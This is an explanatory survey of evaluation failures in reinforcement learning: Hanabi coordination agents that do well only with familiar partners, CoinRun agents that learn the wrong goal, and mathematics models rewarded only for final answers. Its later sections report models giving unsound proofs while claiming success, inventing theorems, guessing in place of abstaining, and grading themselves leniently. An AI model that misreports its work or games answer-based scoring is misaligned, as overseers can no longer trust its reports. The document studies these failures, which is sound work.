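*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a much simpler game to show what can go wrong. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they receive its payoff; otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9.

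In self-play, the two players learn together, so they can settle on any of the nine better levers and score 1 every time. Another training run may settle on a different one, so two separately trained players match only about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do far better if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that strangers can single out from the payoffs alone. But self-play avoids that lever because it pays less with a coordinated partner.

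Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the return when player 1 meets the partner it trained with. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

Here φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, and E averages over all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine equal levers but cannot move the 0.9 lever. A policy that always pulls the fourth lever now earns 0.11 in training, because its relabelled partner pulls that lever only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever still earns 0.9, so training favours it. In 30 training runs, the other-play agents earned 0.9 both with copies of themselves and with agents from other runs.

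Both methods reward the players by the same rules. Other-play changes only the partner assumed when calculating the expected return, and this reverses the ranking of the levers.

### Cross-play between separately trained agents

The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, like the nine equal levers, so swapping red and blue throughout makes no important difference. Agents trained by self-play can use the colours for private codes. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play discourages such codes by randomly relabelling the colours for each player separately in every training game.

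To measure the damage, Hu and colleagues used cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. For two-player teams A and B, the cross-play score is

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²)]

so each team supplies the first player in one pairing and the second player in the other. They trained 12 agents per method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each, and tested every pair over 10,000 games. Agents trained by the basic self-play method averaged 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding other-play left the self-play score at 23.93 but raised cross-play to 15.32. Hu and colleagues also tried an auxiliary task, predicting whether each card was playable, which gave cross-play scores of 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. All four self-play scores lay between 23.93 and 24.09, so they gave no hint of a nearly 20-point spread in cross-play.

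The agents in these pairings knew how to play well but did not understand each other's hints. Each came from a group that averaged about 24 with its usual partners, so weak partners can't explain the drop.

### Twenty people from a board game club

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent, so that neither agent got easier cards.

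The self-play agent had scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 in cross-play. With people it averaged 9.15, and 85% of its games ended with all three lives lost. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people and lost all three lives in 45% of games. It outscored the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, scored lower on three, and tied on two.

Both averages are inflated because Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing their last life. Under the usual rule, 17 of the self-play agent's 20 games would have scored zero, so its average would have been at most 3.75. The other-play agent's average would have been at most 13.75. The comparison also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of other-play, since the self-play agent was an existing one they downloaded, while the other-play agent came from a newer training setup that generated games twice as fast.

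This result would have been hard to predict from the agent's cross-play score of 20.99. Its partners in cross-play differed from it only in their random seed, so they probably shared many habits that people don't have.

### Off-belief learning

Other-play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. Numbers and colours are not interchangeable in Hanabi, so a team can still learn to point out playable cards mainly by number or mainly by colour. Other-play agents usually learn the number convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports an average score of 4.05 when these agents were paired with an agent trained to prefer colours.

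Off-belief learning controls how much an agent infers from its partner's moves. Suppose a partner hints that a card is green. The card is certainly green, but the agent can infer that it is also playable only if the partner follows a convention of hinting playable cards. During training, the agent evaluates each move as if a fixed policy π₀ had made all the earlier moves and the policy being learned, π₁, would make all the later ones. If π₀ chooses at random, a hint reveals only its literal content, so the agent has no convention to rely on. It still learns to give useful hints because it assumes that its partner will act sensibly on them.

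A second network predicts the player's hidden hand, assuming that earlier moves came from π₀, and the agent learns from what would happen next with that hand. Hu and colleagues prove that, for turn-based games, a given π₀ leads to a single π₁, so separate training runs should reach the same policy. They repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀. At this second level, the agent can infer that partners tend to share useful facts, and further levels add more conventions in the same order in every run.

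The trade-off appears in a small guessing game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Self-play agents agree on a meaning for the light and score 10 with copies of themselves, but a separately trained partner is about as likely to misread the light as to read it correctly, and a misreading scores −10. Agents trained with off-belief learning show Bob the animal and score 5 with any partner trained the same way.

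The Hanabi results include scores with an agent that imitates people. Hu and colleagues trained this agent to predict players' moves in about 241,000 two-player and 114,000 three-player games from the website Board Game Arena.

| Players | Training method | With itself | In cross-play | With the human-imitating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| 2 | Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
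| 2 | Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| 2 | Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| 3 | Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| 3 | Off-belief, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Level 1 averages almost 21 points without any conventions, so conventions seem to account for only about three points of a good self-play score. They also cause most of the losses with unfamiliar partners.

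Unlike the other two columns, the last should be compared with the imitating agent's score with itself, which is 21.01 in two-player games but only 17.46 in three-player games. Some of the fall from 23.98 to 12.18 is therefore due to a weak partner. Compared with 17.46, other-play scores about five points lower and off-belief learning about three and a half points lower. Off-belief learning nearly closed the gap between separate training runs but helped much less with the three-player imitator.

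### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work showed that self-play can produce compatible agents if the training setup is right. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used a standard self-play algorithm and changed the size of a bonus for keeping the choice of moves varied. After training, the agents played their most probable move. With a small bonus, two-player teams averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a bonus five times as large, they averaged 24.48 and 24.45. Choosing between these settings by self-play score would favor the small bonus, gaining 0.03 points in self-play but losing nine with unfamiliar partners. In four-player games, the small bonus gave 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play.

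A private code helps only if both players follow it reliably, and heavy randomness during training makes that hard. Forkel and colleagues prove, for an idealised form of training, that a large enough bonus for randomness leads every run to the same policy, though that policy may still be poor. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to close the gap between scores with copies and scores with other partners left the agents barely able to play.

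Sudhakar and colleagues also kept self-play, but described the game to their agent in text instead of a fixed string of bits. They report that the agent cooperates with separately trained copies of itself and with agents built by quite different methods.

Cross-play usually pairs agents trained from different random seeds of one codebase, but in practice different teams would write their own code. To test whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues trained other-play agents for Yokai in 22 variants, 11 of which played well enough to keep. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from another, a difference well within the margin of error. Different seeds therefore seem a fair substitute for independently written code, at least for this game and this training method, which the study did not vary.

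Agents can score much lower when their partners were trained with a different method. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that off-belief agents averaged 23.80 with their own kind but 3.80 with 40 agents trained with four self-play methods. Their own agent, which trained with a varied population of partners, averaged 20.77 with its own kind and 15.95 with the 40 agents. They conclude that off-belief learning lacks a genuine ability to coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

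That goes too far, because the 40 partners also relied heavily on private conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested similar methods with more human-like partners. They trained these partners on over 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved them with reinforcement learning that penalized departures from the human style. The partners average 22.76 when playing with themselves. Across 1,000 games with them, an off-belief agent averaged 21.04, an other-play agent 13.91 and a self-play agent 10.16. The human games all came from a community that shares one family of conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the human-like partners in live play with people. Still, off-belief learning ranks near the top or near the bottom depending on its partners.

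### What the self-play score measured

The self-play scores are still accurate, since the cards were counted correctly and the averages came from thousands of games. A score near 24 is the right one to quote for a team made up entirely of copies. But it doesn't measure cooperation in general, because the partner is part of the task and the score covers only one partner.

According to Dizdarević and colleagues, the original Hanabi benchmark covered both self-play and play with unfamiliar teammates, but most of the progress came in self-play. In self-play, the training objective and the reported score are the same, so improvement is easiest to produce and measure.

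Reporting cross-play scores instead of self-play scores reduces the overlap between the training objective and the evaluation metric. Some overlap remains for other-play, which already trains on something close to its own cross-play score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that self-play and cross-play scores may be only weak-to-moderate predictors of people's preferences for AI teammates in Hanabi.

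Human scores also depend on the partner. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents built on human data outscored experts with more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience when the experts played with a wide range of strangers. When the experts played with other experts, they clearly outscored the agents, although these subgroups contained few games.

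## CoinRun: success on familiar levels and the wrong goal on changed ones

Even when an agent plays without an opponent or partner, its score depends on its environment. If researchers train and test it on a single fixed game level, they cannot tell from a high score alone whether it has general skill or has memorised a route.

### Environment overfitting

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, call the danger environment overfitting, which occurs when a learning algorithm suits the environment used to evaluate it so closely that it performs poorly in others it was meant for. Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A designer who knows the solution can program it in and outscore every algorithm that has to learn it. Honest designers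 can overfit too, because a simulator lets them try as many settings as they like and keep whatever works in that one environment.

Whiteson and colleagues consider it always desirable to fit an algorithm to the whole range of environments it is meant for, but not to fit it to the test at the expense of that range. To prevent the latter, they propose defining a distribution of environments and drawing a new environment from it for each test. In a helicopter competition that worked this way, the wind changed from trial to trial, and the agent had to adapt in flight. Organisers can publish the distribution, which lets researchers compare results over many years, or keep it secret, which protects better against overfitting to the test but requires a trusted third party.

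To show what a single environment can miss, they randomly altered Mountain Car and two other standard tests, changing the scale of the agent's inputs, among other things. An algorithm that estimated the scale clearly beat one with a fixed range wide enough for every version, and roughly matched one that was given the exact range each time. The ability to adapt would have shown no benefit in a single environment, because the designer could have looked up the range.

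Whiteson and colleagues worried less about the learned policy overfitting to its training data, since a simulator can always supply fresh data, but this was too optimistic for deep neural networks. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found that agents that all earned the optimal reward in training could perform drastically differently on test levels. Adding randomness, a common precaution, did not reliably prevent or detect this overfitting.

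### Separate training and test levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI built the video game CoinRun to measure this gap, and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character reaches the coin, dies by touching an obstacle or monster, or has played for 1,000 time steps. Only the coin gives a reward, so the reward is sparse and terminal. Apart from slight discounting, the training objective is proportional to the success rate.

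A program generates each CoinRun level from a number called a seed, which makes it easy to keep training and test levels separate. This is harder in mathematics, where a model may have seen the test problems in its training text. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 16,000, and on an unrestricted supply that produced about two million different levels during training. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, regardless of the number of levels. They measured success over 10,000 episodes on the training levels and 10,000 on new levels from the same generator, with no further learning. They repeated the experiment five times for each of two neural networks.

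| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unrestricted | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

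With 100 training levels, the agents failed about one familiar level in 200 but one new level in three. A developer who ranked the small-network agents by training success would pick the ones trained on 100 levels, which did worst on new levels. Training success also shows little of the difference between the networks. With 500 training levels, their success rates differed by about one point on familiar levels and ten points on new ones.

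When the supply of training levels is unrestricted, the gap between training and test performance almost disappears. Nearly every training episode takes place on a level the agent has never seen, so the average training reward is a fair estimate of success on new levels. The inflated scores came from reusing a small set of levels, not from using the same quantity as both reward and metric.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap with only 500 training levels. Several standard methods from other areas of machine learning helped, including penalising large network weights and covering random patches of the image with random colours. Combining three methods was only slightly better than using one. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of them, though these runs lasted twice as long as most others. This result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues'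 finding that randomness is an unreliable safeguard, because its effect can vary from game to game.

The number of training levels agents need to generalize also varies. In a maze game that Cobbe and colleagues tested, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those but 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

### Moving the coin

In all these CoinRun levels, old and new, the coin was at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agents still avoided monsters and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

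Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a changed environment but behaves as if it had a goal other than the one its reward defined. An agent that ran into the first monster would have failed in a more ordinary way, by losing its skills. The reward was not faulty, since agents received it only for getting the coin. These agents scored poorly on the reward that had trained them, unlike agents that exploit a faulty reward, which score highly on it.

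Testing on more levels of the original kind could not have revealed the problem. Let R be a reward of 1 for collecting the coin and R′ a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand end. When the coin is at the end, every run that earns one also earns the other, so for any policy π,

J_R(π) = J_R′(π)

where each J is the expected return under the reward named in its subscript. Training on such levels gives the agent no reason to learn one goal instead of the other. A million new levels would leave the two sides equal, too. The 98% success rate in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that their agents could cope with unfamiliar terrain, but it is no evidence that they were heading for the coin.

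### How often the agent got the coin anyway

The raw success rate is misleading because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that always moved right, with random jumps, collected it 55.50% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's extra 3.6 points probably came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

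A cleaner comparison is to make the coin invisible. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization*, their agent earned nearly the same reward as when it could see the coin, so it was presumably hitting most coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, but their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

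They also investigated what the agents had learned instead. The coin had always been next to a wall, so an agent might have learned to go to the wall or to keep moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and carried on in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of its network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them, so this part and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different substitutes for the same goal.

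The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization, but describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. This is not quite right, because the agent kept going past that spot when the wall was passable.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys was an easier goal to learn because it came up more often than the reward. The agent learned it without any reward for keys, so leaving out shaped rewards does not guarantee that an agent will learn the intended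 goal.

### Varying the coin's position in training

The obvious fix is to train on some levels where the two goals lead to different places. Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more variation reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, their agents collected coins from anywhere in the level.

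The wrong goal was harder to correct in mazes. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without any rewards from the changed levels. Their company's proprietary method used unlabelled images from 50 such levels to produce two candidate goals, reaching the end and getting the coin. After a person chose the coin goal and the agent trained further on it, the agent collected 71.70% of the moved coins. An agent that pursued both goals, without the person's choice, collected 65.42%. These improvements fall well short of the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem, since the better agent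 still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Unlike the standard agent, both agents had also seen levels with moved coins before the test.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Overfitting to a fixed environment still occurs when training uses only one layout. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and the agent got stuck when either the goal or the lava moved. The case study calls this goal misgeneralization, but the agent arguably lost its skill as well, so its failure is closer to the older problem that Whiteson and colleagues described.

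In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the wrong goal reduces the agent's return on only a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α on average. If α is 1%, the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training is never perfect, so it may well stop there. The agent could then lose nearly all of its return if the levels it meets after training are all of the rare kind.

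In three small maze games, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the games and 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore may not be enough in other games.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's actual return. An agent that ignores moved cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so these methods train it on more of those levels. In the game where the cheese was usually in one corner, agents trained with any of these methods learned the right goal when only 1% of the original levels were revealing. The strongest version did well in all three games at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

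That version calculated the best possible return exactly, which is rarely feasible outside small games. When the method had to estimate that return from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Choosing levels by regret also can't help if no revealing level ever comes up and the method can't create one. The reward also has to be correct on those rare levels, where a designer may never have checked it.

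Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use an agent's training history to predict the goal it had learned. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a second. They then placed two objects in each maze, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

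Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, but they had consistent preferences that nobody had intended. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score for each agent, like those used to rank chess players. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a maze where agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. Knowing that an agent was trained to reach a yellow line is therefore not enough to predict whether it will follow colour or shape when it has to choose between them.

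Early goals also persisted through later training. Brown and Young model this by treating an object's value as the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Training raises both until the total reaches a target, and the features the network learns most easily gain the most. Suppose the target is 1 and shape gets 80% of every increase. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" 0.2. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the total starts at 0.8 and needs to rise by only 0.2, which adds 0.16 to "cross" and 0.04 to "black". The black cross is now worth 1.00, but the red cross is worth 1.16, so the agent would still favour the goal it trained on first.

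These numbers are invented, but the real agents showed both effects. They continued to value features from their first goal, and they valued the new feature less when the two goals shared another feature. The full model, fitted only to agents with one goal, predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out training order did almost as well, so the model may not fully capture order effects. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one learning algorithm and one type of network, and tested the agents only in mazes.

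## Mathematics models rewarded and scored on the final answer

A correct final answer in mathematics is ambiguous in much the same way as reaching the coin at the end of a CoinRun level. A model can reach the right number through a valid argument or by guessing the pattern from a few small cases. When training and testing check only the number, both solutions receive the same reward and the same score.

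### From an answer key to a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts with a pretrained language model and a set of problems with known answers. Each attempt at a problem is an episode, in which the model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a set place, usually a box, where a program can find it.

For each problem, the model writes several solutions, with some randomness so that they differ. The program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm then makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, the size of the adjustment for solution i depends on its advantage

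A_i = r_i − r̄

where r_i is its reward and r̄ is the group's mean reward. If two of eight solutions match the key, r̄ is 0.25, so those two have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six have −0.25. (The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If all eight match or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Rewarding the final answer adjusts the probability of the whole solution. A false step in a solution with the right answer becomes more likely along with the valid steps, while a good argument that ends in an arithmetic slip becomes less likely.

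With a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the expected reward J is the model's accuracy, which is also the usual score on mathematics tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek brought wide attention to the method with its R1 model in January 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) explains that DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers instead of teaching it to follow reasoning examples chosen by people. R1-Zero, an experimental version, was trained with rewards for correct answers and for following the required output format. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek avoided neural networks as graders at this stage to prevent reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. R1 itself went through further stages, including one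 with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek then tested R1 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and only the answer is scored. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 79.8% on the 2024 contest, against 39.2% for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero scored 77.9%, according to Nature Asia. The year's two papers have only 30 questions in total, so the standard error at R1's score is about 7 points, but a 40-point gain is far too large to be noise. It is harder to say how much of such a gain comes from the training itself, since test problems can leak into training text and baselines can be weak.

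### Correct answers with unsound reasoning

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 146 problems with definite answers from three sources and collected solutions from R1 and QwQ-32B, another open model trained with answer-based rewards. Mathematics graduate students with contest experience judged whether every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. Three of them reviewed each judgement in turn. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

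| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public collection | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only 49.6% of those correct answers had sound reasoning. If only sound solutions count as successes, the true success rate p is 58 out of 146, or 39.7%. Of the 88 unsound solutions, 59 had the right answer, so the false-positive rate f is 67%. The success rate measured by checking only the final answer is s = p + (1 − p) × f, or 80.1%.

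A solution counted as unsound if it guessed from examples or assumed what it had to prove, but also if a single step was unjustified or contained a calculation error. Some of the 59 may have needed only a small repair.

Flawed solutions can also spread, because developers often train new models on solutions from older ones. Guo and colleagues say that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from OpenMathReasoning had flawed reasoning. But in their results table, 57.7% is the share of correct answers from that source that had *sound* reasoning, so they may have reversed the figure.

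Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, found an even larger gap on harder problems. Seven evaluators, who were all former national olympiad medallists or had doctoral training in a relevant field, marked five models' solutions to 455 problems from the IMO shortlist, the pool from which each olympiad's questions come. The best model, from DeepSeek, gave fully correct solutions to 3.8% of them, and two models solved none. On problems with a definite answer, the models got between 31% and 63% of the answers right, but the share of those right answers that came with a fully correct solution was zero for three models and 12.5% and 14.3% for the other two. These shares may rest on very few solutions, since the two above zero would fit counts as low as one in eight and two in fourteen.

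The most common flaw in four of the five models was an invented fact, such as a theorem that does not exist. Mahdavi and colleagues conjecture that this happens because developers reward these models for final answers. This is plausible, since an invented theorem goes unpenalized if the answer is right, but they did not test it. Models would probably invent some facts even without such a reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained only to imitate text will make some errors even if the text has none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

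### A contest that grades proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is the next stage for students who do well on the AIME. It has six problems, each worth seven points, and requires complete proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models within hours of the 2025 problems' release, which left little chance that the models had seen them. Each of 11 models attempted every problem four times, and two expert judges marked each solution.

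Seven models scored under 5% of the 42 points, including the original R1, which averaged 2.0 points. Only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. An updated R1 released after the contest scored highest, with 12.6 points (30%), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3.

Some of the mistakes look like effects of answer-based training. Many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem asked only for a proof. On the fifth problem, QwQ correctly worked out that the solutions were all the even numbers, but then boxed the number 2. Models also tended to find a pattern in small cases and assert that it always held without proving it, which is often enough to get a numerical answer right. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts at the second problem in which OpenAI's o3 stated that it could not give a rigorous solution.

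Petrov and colleagues also tried using models as judges, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9. It was lenient in general and did not favour OpenAI's models, which it gave slightly fewer points than others relative to the human marks. Another judge, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks but favoured solutions from OpenAI's models. In early 2025, replacing the answer key with an off-the-shelf model would therefore have swapped one source of false positives for another.

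### Are proofs simply harder?

People also find it harder to prove an answer than to find it, so low proof scores alone do not show that answer-based rewards harmed the models. R1's drop from 79.8% on AIME to 4.8% on USAMO reflects both harder problems and stricter marking.

Guo and colleagues compare two judgements of the same solutions, so differences between problems do not affect the comparison. Their results still suggest that difficulty matters. On the two easier sets, more than half of the correct answers came with sound reasoning, so models trained on answers can produce valid arguments. None of the correct answers to IMO problems came with sound reasoning. Answer accuracy fell only to 42% on those problems, so the answer check inflated the score most on the hardest problems.

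Researchers could test whether the reward causes the bad reasoning by training two copies of one model, one rewarded for correct answers and one for proofs, and having the same judges mark both. None of these three studies did this, but they do show that answer scores overstated how often the models of early 2025 could justify their answers.

### Models trained on whole proofs

By the end of 2025, some systems could write olympiad proofs that experts accepted. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model whose reward comes from a second model that reads the whole proof. To train this verifier, they had experts score proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score s′ came to the expert's score s:

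R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while reporting errors that were not there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model to check whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's score.

The proof-writing model also has to assess its own work. Its reward, if the format is right, is

R = 0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z

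where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof and R_Z measures the accuracy of the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and says so, with accurate reasons, earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Admitting failure therefore pays something, but much less than success.

DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal result. On the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts marked these proofs, so the scores did not come from the grader that had supplied the reward. Shao and colleagues also used their verifier to compare the model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher in every category, but that lead is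 weaker evidence because the model had trained to satisfy that kind of verifier.

The contest results are not directly comparable with the USAMO scores either. For each problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping once one passed all 64 checks. The USAMO scores were averages over single attempts, so some of the improvement comes from using far more computation per problem. The hardest IMO-level problems remained difficult.

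A computer can also check a proof without any judgement if it is written in a programming language for mathematics such as Lean. Lean's software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A wrong proof has almost no chance of passing, so Lean is nearly as reliable a grader as the rules of Go, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Petrov and colleagues point out that a minor slip can cause Lean to reject an essentially valid proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) cites two automated provers from that year, Seed-Prover and Aristotle. Aristotle's developers describe it as "IMO-level".

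The low proof scores from early 2025 are therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can do. DeepSeekMath-V2's results are from November 2025, so they show only the minimum that AI can do in 2026.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Answer checks also don't measure whether a model recognizes its own uncertainty. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with probability q of being right then scores q on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is the better choice whenever q is above 0.

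Kalai and colleagues propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering becomes

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly and have a 10% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. The first model outputs "I don't know" for those 40, while the second guesses and gets about 4 right and 36 wrong. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the second model scores about 64 and the first scores 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first model still scores 60, but the second scores about 64 − 108 = −44.

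Some exams for people have long scored a blank answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues' examples include the AMC, the contest round before the AIME. They also examined ten popular AI benchmarks and found that nine, including two mathematics tests, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could score below an answer rated "fair" despite containing false statements.

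Their argument shows what the best test-taker would do, not what training produces. It also applies even if a model was not trained on the benchmark, because developers who choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores will tend to keep the ones that guess.

### Abstentions before and after training

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared how often models declined to answer factual questions before and after training for reasoning. They measured accuracy only on questions that all the models had attempted. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, the gap is 0 when a model is 70% confident and is right 70% of the time.

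| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Fine-tuned on R1's solutions | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
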